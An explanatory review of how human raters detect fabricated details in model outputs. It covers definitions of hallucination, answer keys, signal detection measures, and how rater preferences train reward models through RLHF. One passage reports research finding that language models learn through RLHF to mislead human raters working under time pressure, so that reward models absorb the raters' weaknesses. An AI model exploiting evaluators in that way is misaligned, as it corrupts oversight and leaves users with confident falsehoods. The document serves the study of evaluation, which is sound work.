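# How well human raters detect fabricated details in model outputs

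## What a fabricated detail is and how raters come to judge one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text that sometimes contains unsupported details, such as a quotation nobody spoke or a ruling no court issued. Researchers usually call these hallucinations. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes them as plausible output with fabricated or inaccurate content that can arise without any intent to deceive, and "fabricated" implies no intent here either. Developers and researchers ask people, known as raters, to catch such details. They do this directly when they evaluate a model, and less directly when they ask raters which of two answers is better and train a model on the choices.

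*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model summarises a news article about an imaginary company, TechCorp. In the article, quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion, analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and the chief executive, Jane Smith, blamed supply chain disruptions for the shortfall. The model's summary is roughly that TechCorp beat expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and that Smith praised the company's strong performance despite supply chain challenges.

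A *claim* is one statement in an answer that a rater can check on its own. This summary contains about four. The claims about revenue and supply chain trouble are *supported*, which means that the evidence the rater judges against, here the article, backs them. The article contradicts the claim about expectations, and Smith's praise appears nowhere in it. A *fabricated detail* is a specific claim that the model presents as fact although nothing supports it, and the praise is a clear example.

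A rater's verdict depends on the unit being judged. Both sentences of the summary contain an error, so a rater who works sentence by sentence finds all of it bad, while a rater who works claim by claim finds half of it sound. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers build tests for hallucination, warn against comparing scores across tests that divide answers differently. The phrase "presents as fact" also matters, because a guess that the model labels as a guess is not a fabrication. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims.

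Several other faults resemble fabrication. For example, a claim can be false without being fabricated. If the article had misprinted the company's revenue, a summary that repeated the misprint would be wrong, but the article would still support it.

Unverifiable claims are harder to classify. Belikova and Rykov sort claims into supported, contradicted and undetermined, and researchers disagree about how to treat the last group. Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if at least one claim in it is false, so an undetermined claim is not enough. Datasets with only two labels, supported and unsupported, count such a claim as an error. The definition used here does the same if the claim is specific. A question in *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why. It asks about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, which does not exist. A model that describes the shop's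 unique collection of novels has made the collection up, but no record contradicts the description because there are no records of the shop. By contrast, a rater has nothing to check in a remark that a novel is moving.

An outdated claim once had support. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo rather than Paris. They don't call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data. This distinction is reasonable for describing the model but of little use to raters, who can't see the training data and can only check current records. Labels based on current facts will therefore mix outdated answers with invented ones.

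An answer can also mislead by omission. Suppose the TechCorp summary had given only the revenue and the supply chain trouble. Every claim would have support, so checking claim by claim would find nothing wrong, but the reader would never learn that the company had missed its target. Some raters' instructions cover misleading answers too. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked raters at OpenAI for answers that were accurate and did not mislead. Under their instructions, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should reject the premise, and a reply that the matter is "not totally clear" fails even though it invents nothing.

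### Judging against a source and judging against the world

Whether a claim has support depends on where the rater is supposed to look. In summarisation, or when a model answers from documents it has retrieved, the rater checks the claim against a supplied source. The rater needs the whole source, time to read it, and a clear rule that outside knowledge does not count. Reading time is a constraint because sources can be long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a test set whose source texts average 9,300 characters, with the longest at 94,000.

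For an open question there is no such document. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for novels about alienation and surrealism. The description of the novels is fair, but the prize went to Jon Fosse. A rater can catch the error only by already knowing who won or by looking it up. The rater therefore needs access to reliable records, some idea of which records are reliable, and the date for which the answer should be correct.

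The two standards can lead to opposite judgments of the same words. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article does not mention the year of the election, but one model's summary and a journalist's summary both correctly give it as 2016. A rater checking against the article should flag "2016" as unsupported, while a rater checking against the world should accept it. The definition still applies in this case, but only because it refers to the evidence the rater is told to use. If a study leaves this instruction vague, it will record disagreement between raters who are both right.

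Maynez and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on whether a summary may add true details that are not in the article, but they favoured allowing it. The stricter rule of flagging every addition still had some practical merit, because more than 90% of the details added by their 2020 systems were wrong, so raters would rarely have flagged a true one. With models whose additions are more often true, raters following this rule would flag more true statements.

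A true statement can come with a fabricated citation. Suppose a model correctly states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but cites a journal article that does not exist. The claim about water has support, so a rater who asks only whether the main statement is true will accept the whole sentence, including the fabricated claim about the article. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, defines a hallucinated citation as a plausible reference that matches no valid scholarly record, and attributes the harm to the broken chain of evidence between a claim and its source.

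Even a rater who follows a reference may not be able to tell whether it is fabricated. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models. They called an address hallucinated if it failed to open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, held no copy from any date. Between 3% and 13% of addresses met both conditions, depending on the model. Other dead links had once led to real pages, and a rater who only clicks the link cannot tell the two kinds apart. A working link doesn't show that the citation is accurate either, since Rao and colleagues also describe quotations that do not appear on the page cited for them.

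### How human judgments enter training

Preference training means training a model toward answers that people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues used to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In outline, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. (OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors instead ranked four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise choices.) The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them without a rater, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting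 model.

OpenAI's raters could tick a box for hallucination, but the reward model learned from their rankings, which don't identify the fabricated claim. If a rater fails to notice that Jane Smith's praise is invented and prefers the cheerful summary to a duller, correct one, the training data gains another example in which an answer with an invented detail is ranked higher.

Even a rater who notices an error may not penalize it. Ouyang and colleagues told OpenAI's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, and reversed the order only for the final evaluations. A rater labelling training data could therefore spot a fabricated detail and still follow the instructions by choosing the answer that contained it. Because such a choice reflects the rater's priorities, it is weak evidence of what the rater could detect.

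*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that this procedure tends to blur: what developers want, such as a correct answer; the rating a person gives under time pressure; and the score from a reward model that imitates such ratings. Developers substitute the second for the first, and the third for the second, to reduce costs. The reward model picks up the raters' weaknesses along with their knowledge.

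Preference training is no longer the only training a model gets after its initial training on text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable results. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it has more difficulty checking four paragraphs about a minor poet. Training for answers like these still relies heavily on human preferences, either direct or imitated.

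### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty training here means training a model to assert only what it has grounds for and to admit when it has none. Accuracy training aims to increase the share of correct answers. The two overlap, but improving honesty can lower accuracy. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest, getting 5 right by luck. It scores 65 and makes up 35 wrong answers. If it is trained to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, its score falls to 60, but it no longer makes up answers. Bang and colleagues likewise note that abstaining when uncertain prevents hallucinated content without adding knowledge, whereas giving the model documents can add knowledge.

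Honesty is also harder to measure. Ouyang and colleagues observe that measuring it would require comparing a model's output with its "belief" about the correct answer. They saw no way to read off that belief, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. This large improvement in the output doesn't show whether the model became more candid about its ignorance or just better at the task. Raters also see only the answer and not the grounds for it, so they can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

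### Where the true label comes from

To measure how many fabricated claims raters miss, a researcher needs an answer key that does not depend on those raters. The three common ways to get one each distort the result somewhat.

Researchers can plant errors by changing a name or a figure in an accurate text, so they know exactly where each error is. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) justifies this method by arguing that natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. In *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations, about 1.7 per 100 reviews. At that rate, finding 200 natural examples would mean checking about 11,600 reviews.

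Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues trained an automatic detector on several datasets and scored it by F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. It scored 99.6% where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 66% to 67% on two sets of natural errors. They add that planted and natural errors look similar to people, so people may not find the planted ones easier to detect, even though the detector did. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found that six automatic judges did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on factual contradictions when another model had inserted the errors, but the gap was not consistent on a set of natural errors. Chen and colleagues also point out that the labels on planted errors can be wrong, because a model told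 to hallucinate sometimes fails to, and the supposedly clean text may contain an error.

A second method is to collect natural errors by letting models answer ordinary prompts and having people mark the errors afterwards. (Some researchers take a middle course and withhold the documents a model needs, so that it errs more often; Belikova and Rykov caution that such sets overrepresent the kind of failure this provokes.) The errors are real, but the answer key depends on how accurately people marked them. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines 1,546 cases in which refined labels for RAGTruth, a widely used dataset of this kind, differ from the original ones. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing and the refined labels contain at least one hallucination. Unsupported generalisations were the largest group of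 additions, followed by errors of number or logic. Such omissions are a serious defect in a study of raters, because a careful rater who flags an error missing from the key is scored as raising a false alarm, meaning that they flagged a supported claim.

The remaining method is to have experts decide the correct answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues used it for questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words. Three to five people with unlimited time settled the answers, and the raters being tested then had three minutes each. This method comes closest to judging raters by what a patient reader would conclude, but Wen and colleagues consider it too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation.

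Annotators can also agree and still be wrong. Chen and colleagues, who sent disputed sentences to as many as six annotators, report that after two rounds of training a single annotator was right about 77% of the time and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, two who agreed would have been right about 92% of the time with only two labels to choose from, and more often with the four they had. The lower figure suggests that they tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. Experts with unlimited time presumably share fewer errors, but those they do share stay in the answer key, and more votes from similar readers will not remove them.

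## Sensitivity and response bias

A researcher with an answer key can sort a rater's verdicts into four groups. Each verdict is on one item, which may be a single claim or a whole answer. A *hit* is a fabricated item that the rater flags, and a *miss* is one that the rater accepts. A *false alarm* is a supported item that the rater flags, and a *correct acceptance* is one that the rater accepts. Two rates summarise all four groups. The hit rate is the share of fabricated items that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of supported items flagged.

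Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a rater who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one kind of item and then compute an accuracy score. If raters see only fabricated answers, researchers can't tell whether a high score reflects skill at spotting fabrications or a tendency to flag answers in general.

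Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and entered psychology through experiments on hearing and vision, separates sensitivity from response bias. It assumes that a rater combines everything they notice about an item into a single internal quantity, the evidence for fabrication. A reader of the TechCorp summary might find Jane Smith's praise odd beside a missed target and might not remember seeing it in the article, and both impressions would add to the evidence. The amount of evidence varies between items, and also for the same item as the rater's attention changes. Fabricated items produce more evidence on average, but a true and surprising figure can look suspicious, and a plausible fabrication can raise no doubts. A plot of how often each amount occurs therefore shows two overlapping bell curves, one for supported items and one for fabricated items. The rater flags any item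 whose evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

*Sensitivity* is the distance between the two curves. *Response bias* is the position of the criterion. If the rater lowers the criterion, hits and false alarms both increase. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves overlap less.

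Both quantities follow from the two rates. Let the supported curve have its centre at 0 and the fabricated curve its centre at d', and let both have a standard deviation of 1. The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. If the rater flags everything above a level k, the false-alarm rate F is the share of the supported curve above k, which means that k = −z(F). The hit rate H is the share of the fabricated curve above k, so d' − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives

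d' = z(H) − z(F).

The neutral point lies halfway between the centres, at d'/2, and c is the distance from there to k:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A d' of 0 means the rater cannot tell fabricated details from supported ones. A positive c means the rater needs more than the neutral amount of evidence before flagging a detail, and so leans toward accepting. Some authors drop the minus sign. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve (here, the curve for supported details), so its neutral value is d'/2 instead of 0. In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the hit rate rather than d'.

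### Two raters with the same accuracy

Suppose rater A flags 40% of fabricated items and 10% of supported ones, while rater B flags 65% and 35%. On a set with equal numbers of each kind, both are 65% accurate, since A is right about 40% of the fabricated items and 90% of the supported ones, and B is right about 65% of both. But they differ in sensitivity (d') and response bias (c). For A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 1.03 and c is 0.77. For B, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.35) is −0.39, so d' is 0.77 and c is 0. A is better at telling fabricated items from supported ones but is reluctant to flag.

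| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 65% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| d' | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0 by convention |
| c | 0.77 | 0 | no finite value |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, 50% fabricated | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 5% fabricated | 87.5% | 65% | 95% |

The two raters' accuracies differ when fabrications are rarer. If 5% of 2,000 items are fabricated, A catches 40 of the 100 fabrications and raises 190 false alarms, while B catches 65 and raises 665. A's accuracy is now 87.5% and B's is still 65%, although neither has changed how they judge an item. A rater who accepts every item is more accurate than both, at 95%. A rate of 5% is realistic for some material, such as the cited web addresses that Rao and colleagues tested.

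The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a rater's hit rate against their false-alarm rate for every possible criterion, with d' held fixed. A's curve lies above B's throughout. At B's false-alarm rate of 35%, A would catch 74% of fabrications, compared with B's 65%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, B would catch 30%, compared with A's 40%.

The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Landy proves that it equals the probability that a random fabricated item produces more evidence than a random supported one, so it also predicts choices between two items. If the bell curves have equal widths, the area is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of d'/√2.

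The area does not measure the criterion, however. Two systems with the same area can have very different criteria and need different remedies, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a study of how well language models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People with the same area can differ in this way too. An instruction to flag more readily could help A, while B needs better evidence, such as a source to check against. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in factories, where inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and this finding led to remedies that would not work for a loss of sensitivity.

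### Where the criterion should be

The best criterion depends on how common fabrications are and on what each error costs. Landy's derivation starts from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed evidence is for a fabricated item and for a supported one. The rater should flag an item if this ratio exceeds

(share supported ÷ share fabricated) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

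With bell curves of equal width, the best value of c is the natural logarithm of that product, divided by d'.

If half the items are fabricated and both errors are equally bad, the product is 1 and the best c is 0. If 5% are fabricated, the product is 19, and A's best c rises to 2.86. With that criterion, A would flag fewer than 1 in 100 fabricated items. A bonus for accuracy on ordinary model output would therefore reward A for accepting almost everything.

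If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best c returns to 0 even when only 5% of items are fabricated. A's criterion of 0.77 would suit someone who thought a miss about 8.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss does 30 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, A's errors on the 2,000 items above do 1,990 units of harm and B's do 1,715, so the less sensitive rater would be the better choice here. But A could lower the total to about 1,490 by adopting a neutral criterion, which B already has.

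Someone has to judge how harmful it is to miss a fabricated detail and how harmful it is to flag an accurate one, and the answer will differ between a recipe and a legal brief. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes applying signal detection theory to language models in nuclear power, where relying on an unreliable model and ignoring a reliable one can both do damage.

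According to Landy, when one kind of item becomes rarer or one kind of error more serious, people typically move the criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the formula requires. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that this may be because observers try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms. If a rater as sensitive as A made equal numbers of each with 5% fabrications, c would be about 1.23, well short of the formula's 2.86. The rater would still miss about 76% of fabrications, compared with 30% on a balanced set.

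A hit rate from a balanced test may therefore be too high for ordinary output. This fits visual search experiments, where hits and false alarms typically both decline when targets are rare, according to Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. But Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, discuss a simple categorisation task in which rarity had the opposite effect, and they found that the effect depends on feedback. It would be risky to assume the size or even the direction of the shift for people who read text and never learn which of their verdicts were wrong.

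### Accuracy, confidence and agreement

A and B have the same accuracy but different sensitivity. Wixted gives an example of the reverse, with the same sensitivity but different accuracy, from a test of memory for faces. One participant correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old, so 84% of their answers are correct. Another has rates of 98% and 50%, so 74% are correct. Both have a d' of about 2, but the second participant is much readier to call a face old.

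Percent correct and sensitivity are often correlated in practice. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 lie-detection experiments, with 32,776 judgments, and found an almost perfect correlation between the two. Percent correct is therefore a reasonable substitute for sensitivity when experiments use similar mixes of items and people have similar biases. It is a poor substitute when comparing a balanced test with ordinary output, or a cautious rater with a suspicious one.

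In signal detection theory, a rater feels sure about an item when its evidence is far from the criterion. A rater with a very high criterion will find most items far below it, and so will accept them with great confidence even if d' is close to 0. It is more useful to measure whether the rater is surer of correct verdicts than of wrong ones. Landy describes a measure of this called meta-d'. It is the d' that would produce the observed link between confidence and correctness if the rater used all the available evidence to judge their own confidence. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' shows how much of the evidence behind the verdicts also informs the confidence.

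Many evaluations report agreement between raters as a sign of quality, so it is easily mistaken for sensitivity. Two raters who accept every item agree perfectly but detect no fabrications. Agreement also depends on the mix of items. Suppose two raters both have A's rates and make their errors independently. They agree on 52% of fabricated items (both flag 16% and both accept 36%) and on 82% of supported items. They would agree on 67% of a balanced set but 80.5% of a set with 5% fabrications, even though their ability to detect fabrications is the same in both sets.

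Disagreement between raters is also ambiguous, because they may see the same evidence in a model output and differ only in how much they require before calling a detail fabricated. Researchers need an answer key to tell whether this is the case. Stanislaw and Todorov recount a similar problem among radiologists in the 1940s, who were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently. Researchers found that differing response biases were partly to blame, and radiologists were then told to go through all the images with a low criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a high criterion.

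### Converting published rates

Many papers treat approval as the positive response, which reverses the meaning of "hit" and "false alarm". In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave 120 students a hard 30-question multiple-choice quiz with help from a simulated chatbot. The chatbot gave correct answers to 21 questions and hallucinated answers to the other 9. It wrote in a neutral tone for one group and a polite tone for the other. A "hit" meant choosing the chatbot's correct answer, and a "false alarm" meant choosing its hallucinated one. The neutral group had a hit rate of 0.64 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25, compared with 0.62 and 0.20 for the polite group.

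The reported acceptance rates fit the quiz scores if they are shares of all 30 questions. In that case, the neutral group accepted about 83% of the hallucinated answers (0.25 ÷ 0.30) and 91% of the correct ones (0.64 ÷ 0.70), and the polite group accepted 67% and 89%. If the rates are instead shares of the hallucinated and correct answers separately, the neutral group rejected 75% of hallucinated answers and 36% of correct ones. With fabrication as the signal, that gives a d' of 1.03 and a slight bias toward flagging. But on that reading the polite group could have scored at most 67%, even if every student who rejected a hallucination had then found the right answer, and it scored 69%.

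On this second reading, d' is roughly 0.4 for the neutral group and 0.8 for the polite group, and c is roughly 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. Pak and colleagues' conclusion still holds that the polite tone went with better discrimination and more caution, and the difference in sensitivity looks larger than the modest one they report. However, both groups now lean strongly toward accepting what the chatbot wrote. Before using a published hit rate, a reader should check which response counts as positive and which items are in the denominator.

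### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that the evidence for both kinds of item follows bell curves of the same width and varies along one dimension, and that pooled raters and items are alike enough to share one d' and one c. They also assume that a change in bias does not change sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this assumption on language models by changing prompts in ways meant to shift only the criterion. In the 14 comparisons where no condition was close to its limits, the criterion moved reliably every time and d' only three times. This is reassuring about the method, although people may behave differently.

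The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is doubtful for fabrications. Some fabrications are obvious to a rater who knows the subject, and others give no sign of being false, so the evidence from fabricated items probably varies more than the evidence from supported ones. If it does, d' changes with the criterion even when the curves stay the same. This could invalidate the comparison between A and B. If the fabricated curve is 1.4 times as wide as the supported one, the two raters lie on the same ROC curve, which means they are equally sensitive and differ only in their criteria.

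Confidence ratings let a researcher compare the widths of the two curves, which a single pair of rates can't do. Raters grade each item from 1 (surely supported) to 5 (surely fabricated), and the researcher counts first only the 5s as flags, then the 4s and 5s, and so on. This gives four points on the ROC curve. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the supported curve divided by that of the fabricated one, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. Cacioli notes that the slope is typically about 0.8 in tests of people's recognition memory.

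Once the slope s is known, an unequal-variance fit replaces d' with a measure called d_a:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

With a slope of 0.8, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.77, so most of A's apparent advantage disappears. With a slope of 0.71, which corresponds to the 1.4 above, both score 0.76.

The single dimension can fail in several ways. A rater who looks a claim up may either find a contradiction or find nothing, with little in between. Landy describes threshold models for such cases, whose ROC is two straight lines instead of a smooth curve. Ratings can help show which shape fits. The criterion may also depend on the content. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to tell true from false information as separate from two biases, a general tendency to call things true or false and a tendency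 to accept whatever suits one's own views. A rater who is strict with unwelcome claims and lenient with welcome ones can have an average c of 0 and look unbiased.

Pooling raters causes a similar distortion. For example, two raters might both have a d' of 2, but one has a c of 1 and the other a c of −1. The cautious one has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and the suspicious one has rates of 98% and 50%. If a researcher averages their rates before applying the formulas, d' is 1.28 and c is 0, which understates both raters' sensitivity and hides their strong, opposite biases.

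Computing d' for each rater separately avoids this but creates another difficulty. Raters often judge few items, and one who flags none of 20 supported items has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which z is minus infinity. The log-linear correction, a common remedy, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses it to study when models refuse requests. For a rater who flags 8 of 20 fabricated items and none of 20 supported items, the corrected d' is 1.74. At the same rates with 200 items of each kind, it is 2.56, so corrected values from tests of different lengths are hard to compare.

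The correction can mislead badly when the set is unbalanced. If a rater accepts every item in a set of 20 fabricated and 20 supported items, it correctly gives a d' of 0. If the set has 5 fabricated and 95 supported items, it gives a d' of 1.18, which is higher than rater A's, even though the rater who accepted everything detected no fabrications.

Multilevel models handle sparse data and differences between raters and items in one analysis. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) explains the method for judgments of lies and truths. The model predicts each verdict and estimates a separate d' and c for each rater. It also accounts for items that attract flags whether or not they contain fabrications, just as some people seem dishonest even when they tell the truth. Estimates for a rater with few verdicts draw on data from the other raters, so rates of 0 or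 1 need no correction.

These models also give more realistic margins of error. Zloteanu and Vuorre's example uses synthetic data patterned on a real experiment, with 106 people judging 40 statements each. The estimated d' is almost exactly 0, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating the 4,240 judgments as independent would give an interval of only about ±0.08. Adding raters would do little to reduce the uncertainty from having only 40 statements, so a study of fabricated details needs many different fabrications as well as many raters.

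## Judging one answer and choosing between two

The measures d' and c describe a rater who judges one item at a time. Most preference data come from *paired comparisons*, in which a rater picks the better of two answers. The rater flags nothing in this task, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The choices still carry information about sensitivity, which two statistical models can extract.

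### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, dealt with qualities that people can compare but have no ruler for, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter in a bell curve around a typical value S, with standard deviation σ, and the person picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. The share of choices that each specimen wins then shows how far apart the typical values are:

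S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

Here x₁₂ is the z-score corresponding to the share of choices that specimen 1 wins, and r is the correlation between the two impressions in the same comparison. In the simplest version, Thurstone's Case V, the impressions are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, σ. With σ as the unit, the formula simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = √2 × x₁₂.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the other model in 1952. Each item i has a positive worth π, and the probability that it beats item j is

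P(i beats j) = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ).

An item with three times the worth of its rival therefore wins 75% of the time. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on chess. If an item's score s is the natural logarithm of its worth, the probability that item i beats item j is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), which depends only on the difference between their scores. Thurstone's model has this property too, but uses a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice.

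A reward model extends the second formula to answers that no rater has seen, because it is a network that computes its score r from the text. For each recorded choice, developers calculate

loss = −ln [1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected))],

and adjust the network to make the average loss smaller. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model this way. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.27 if the preferred answer is ahead by 1.15, and rises to 1.43 if it is behind by the same amount. Each adjustment pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, and the push is stronger when the network had expected the opposite choice. Suppose that in 100 similar pairs raters chose the clean answer 76 times and the fabricated one 24 times. The average loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(76 ÷ 24), or about 1.15.

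The loss depends only on differences between scores, so developers could add 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing the loss. No particular score therefore means that an answer is supported, and a high score shows only that the answer would probably be chosen over other answers to the same prompt.

### Why comparison helps an ideal rater

Suppose that exactly one of two answers contains a fabricated detail, and that the rater's only task is to pick the clean one. The fabricated answer produces an amount of evidence drawn from a bell curve centred at d', and the clean answer an amount from a curve centred at 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. The rater picks the answer with less evidence against it, and is right whenever the fabricated answer's evidence minus the clean answer's is above 0. This difference has a mean of d'. If the two amounts vary independently, its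 variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2. It follows that

share correct = Φ(d' ÷ √2),

where Φ, the inverse of z, gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. An unbiased rater who judges single answers is right Φ(d' ÷ 2) of the time. For a d' of 1 the two results are 76% and 69%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, give the same 76% for an observer who must say which of two intervals contained a faint signal.

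| d' | Correct on single answers, no bias | Correct when comparing | Bradley–Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 1 | 69% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% | 1.78 |
| 2 | 84% | 92% | 2.46 |

The rater reads equally well in both columns of results. Comparison helps because both answers provide evidence about which one contains the fabrication. The left-minus-right difference in evidence centres on d' if the fabrication is on the left and on −d' if it is on the right. These centres are 2d' apart, twice the separation for a single answer, but the scatter is only √2 times as large.

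The gain disappears if the rater gives each answer a verdict and then compares only the verdicts. Rater A from the earlier example flags 40% of fabricated items and 10% of supported ones. A would reach the same verdict on both answers in 58% of pairs, usually that both are fine, and would have to guess. Overall, A would be correct on 65% of pairs, the same as with single answers. If A instead chose whichever answer seemed even slightly less doubtful, A would be correct on 77%. Rater B, who was also 65% correct on single answers, would reach only 71% this way, so comparison reveals a difference in sensitivity that their equal accuracy on single answers hid.

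Forced choice has this advantage, but it measures thresholds less precisely. Lesmes and colleagues note that, with the same number of trials, threshold estimates from yes/no tasks vary about 25% to 50% as much as those from forced choice, where guessing gets half the answers right.

The gap in the last column of the table reflects how often raters reject a fabrication, not how serious it is. An invented drug dose and an invented middle name will both have a gap of 1.15 if raters reject each 76% of the time.

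### Which biases cancel

A rater's general tendency to accept answers cancels out when they compare two. If they discount the evidence of fabrication in both answers by the same amount, the difference between the two stays the same. A rater who would accept every answer shown alone could therefore still choose well between two.

Thurstone described something similar in judges of handwriting, who see more merit in both specimens when they are in a generous mood. His formula represents this as a positive correlation, r, between the judge's reactions to the two specimens. A positive r makes comparison even more accurate, because fluctuations that affect both answers equally don't change which one the rater chooses. With a d' of 1, an r of 0.5 raises the share of correct choices from 76% to 84%.

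A rater's preference for one position lowers their accuracy even when the order of the answers is randomised. If a rater with a d' of 1 gives the first answer a bonus worth half a unit of evidence, they will be right 64% of the time when the fabricated answer comes first and 86% of the time when it comes second. Randomising the order stops the bonus from favouring any one model, but average accuracy is 75%, slightly below what the rater could achieve without the bonus. Bradley describes a model that accounts for order by multiplying the worth of the first item by a constant. He remarks that neither of the order models he reviews quite justifies the usual practice of balancing the two orders.

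This bias is common in perception experiments. *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures* (Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney, 2008) reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories and found little evidence that choices between two intervals are unbiased. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), another reanalysis, describes order effects as strong and prevalent.

People comparing two texts seem less prone to order bias than people comparing two brief flashes, perhaps because they can look back at the first text. The raters behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points, though this may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second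 answer almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, chose it more than 60% of the time. Raters with opposite biases could also produce an even split, so showing the same pair again in reverse order is more informative. Watts, Gumma and colleagues did this for a tenth of their pairs in *PARIKSHA* (2024), and on average more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

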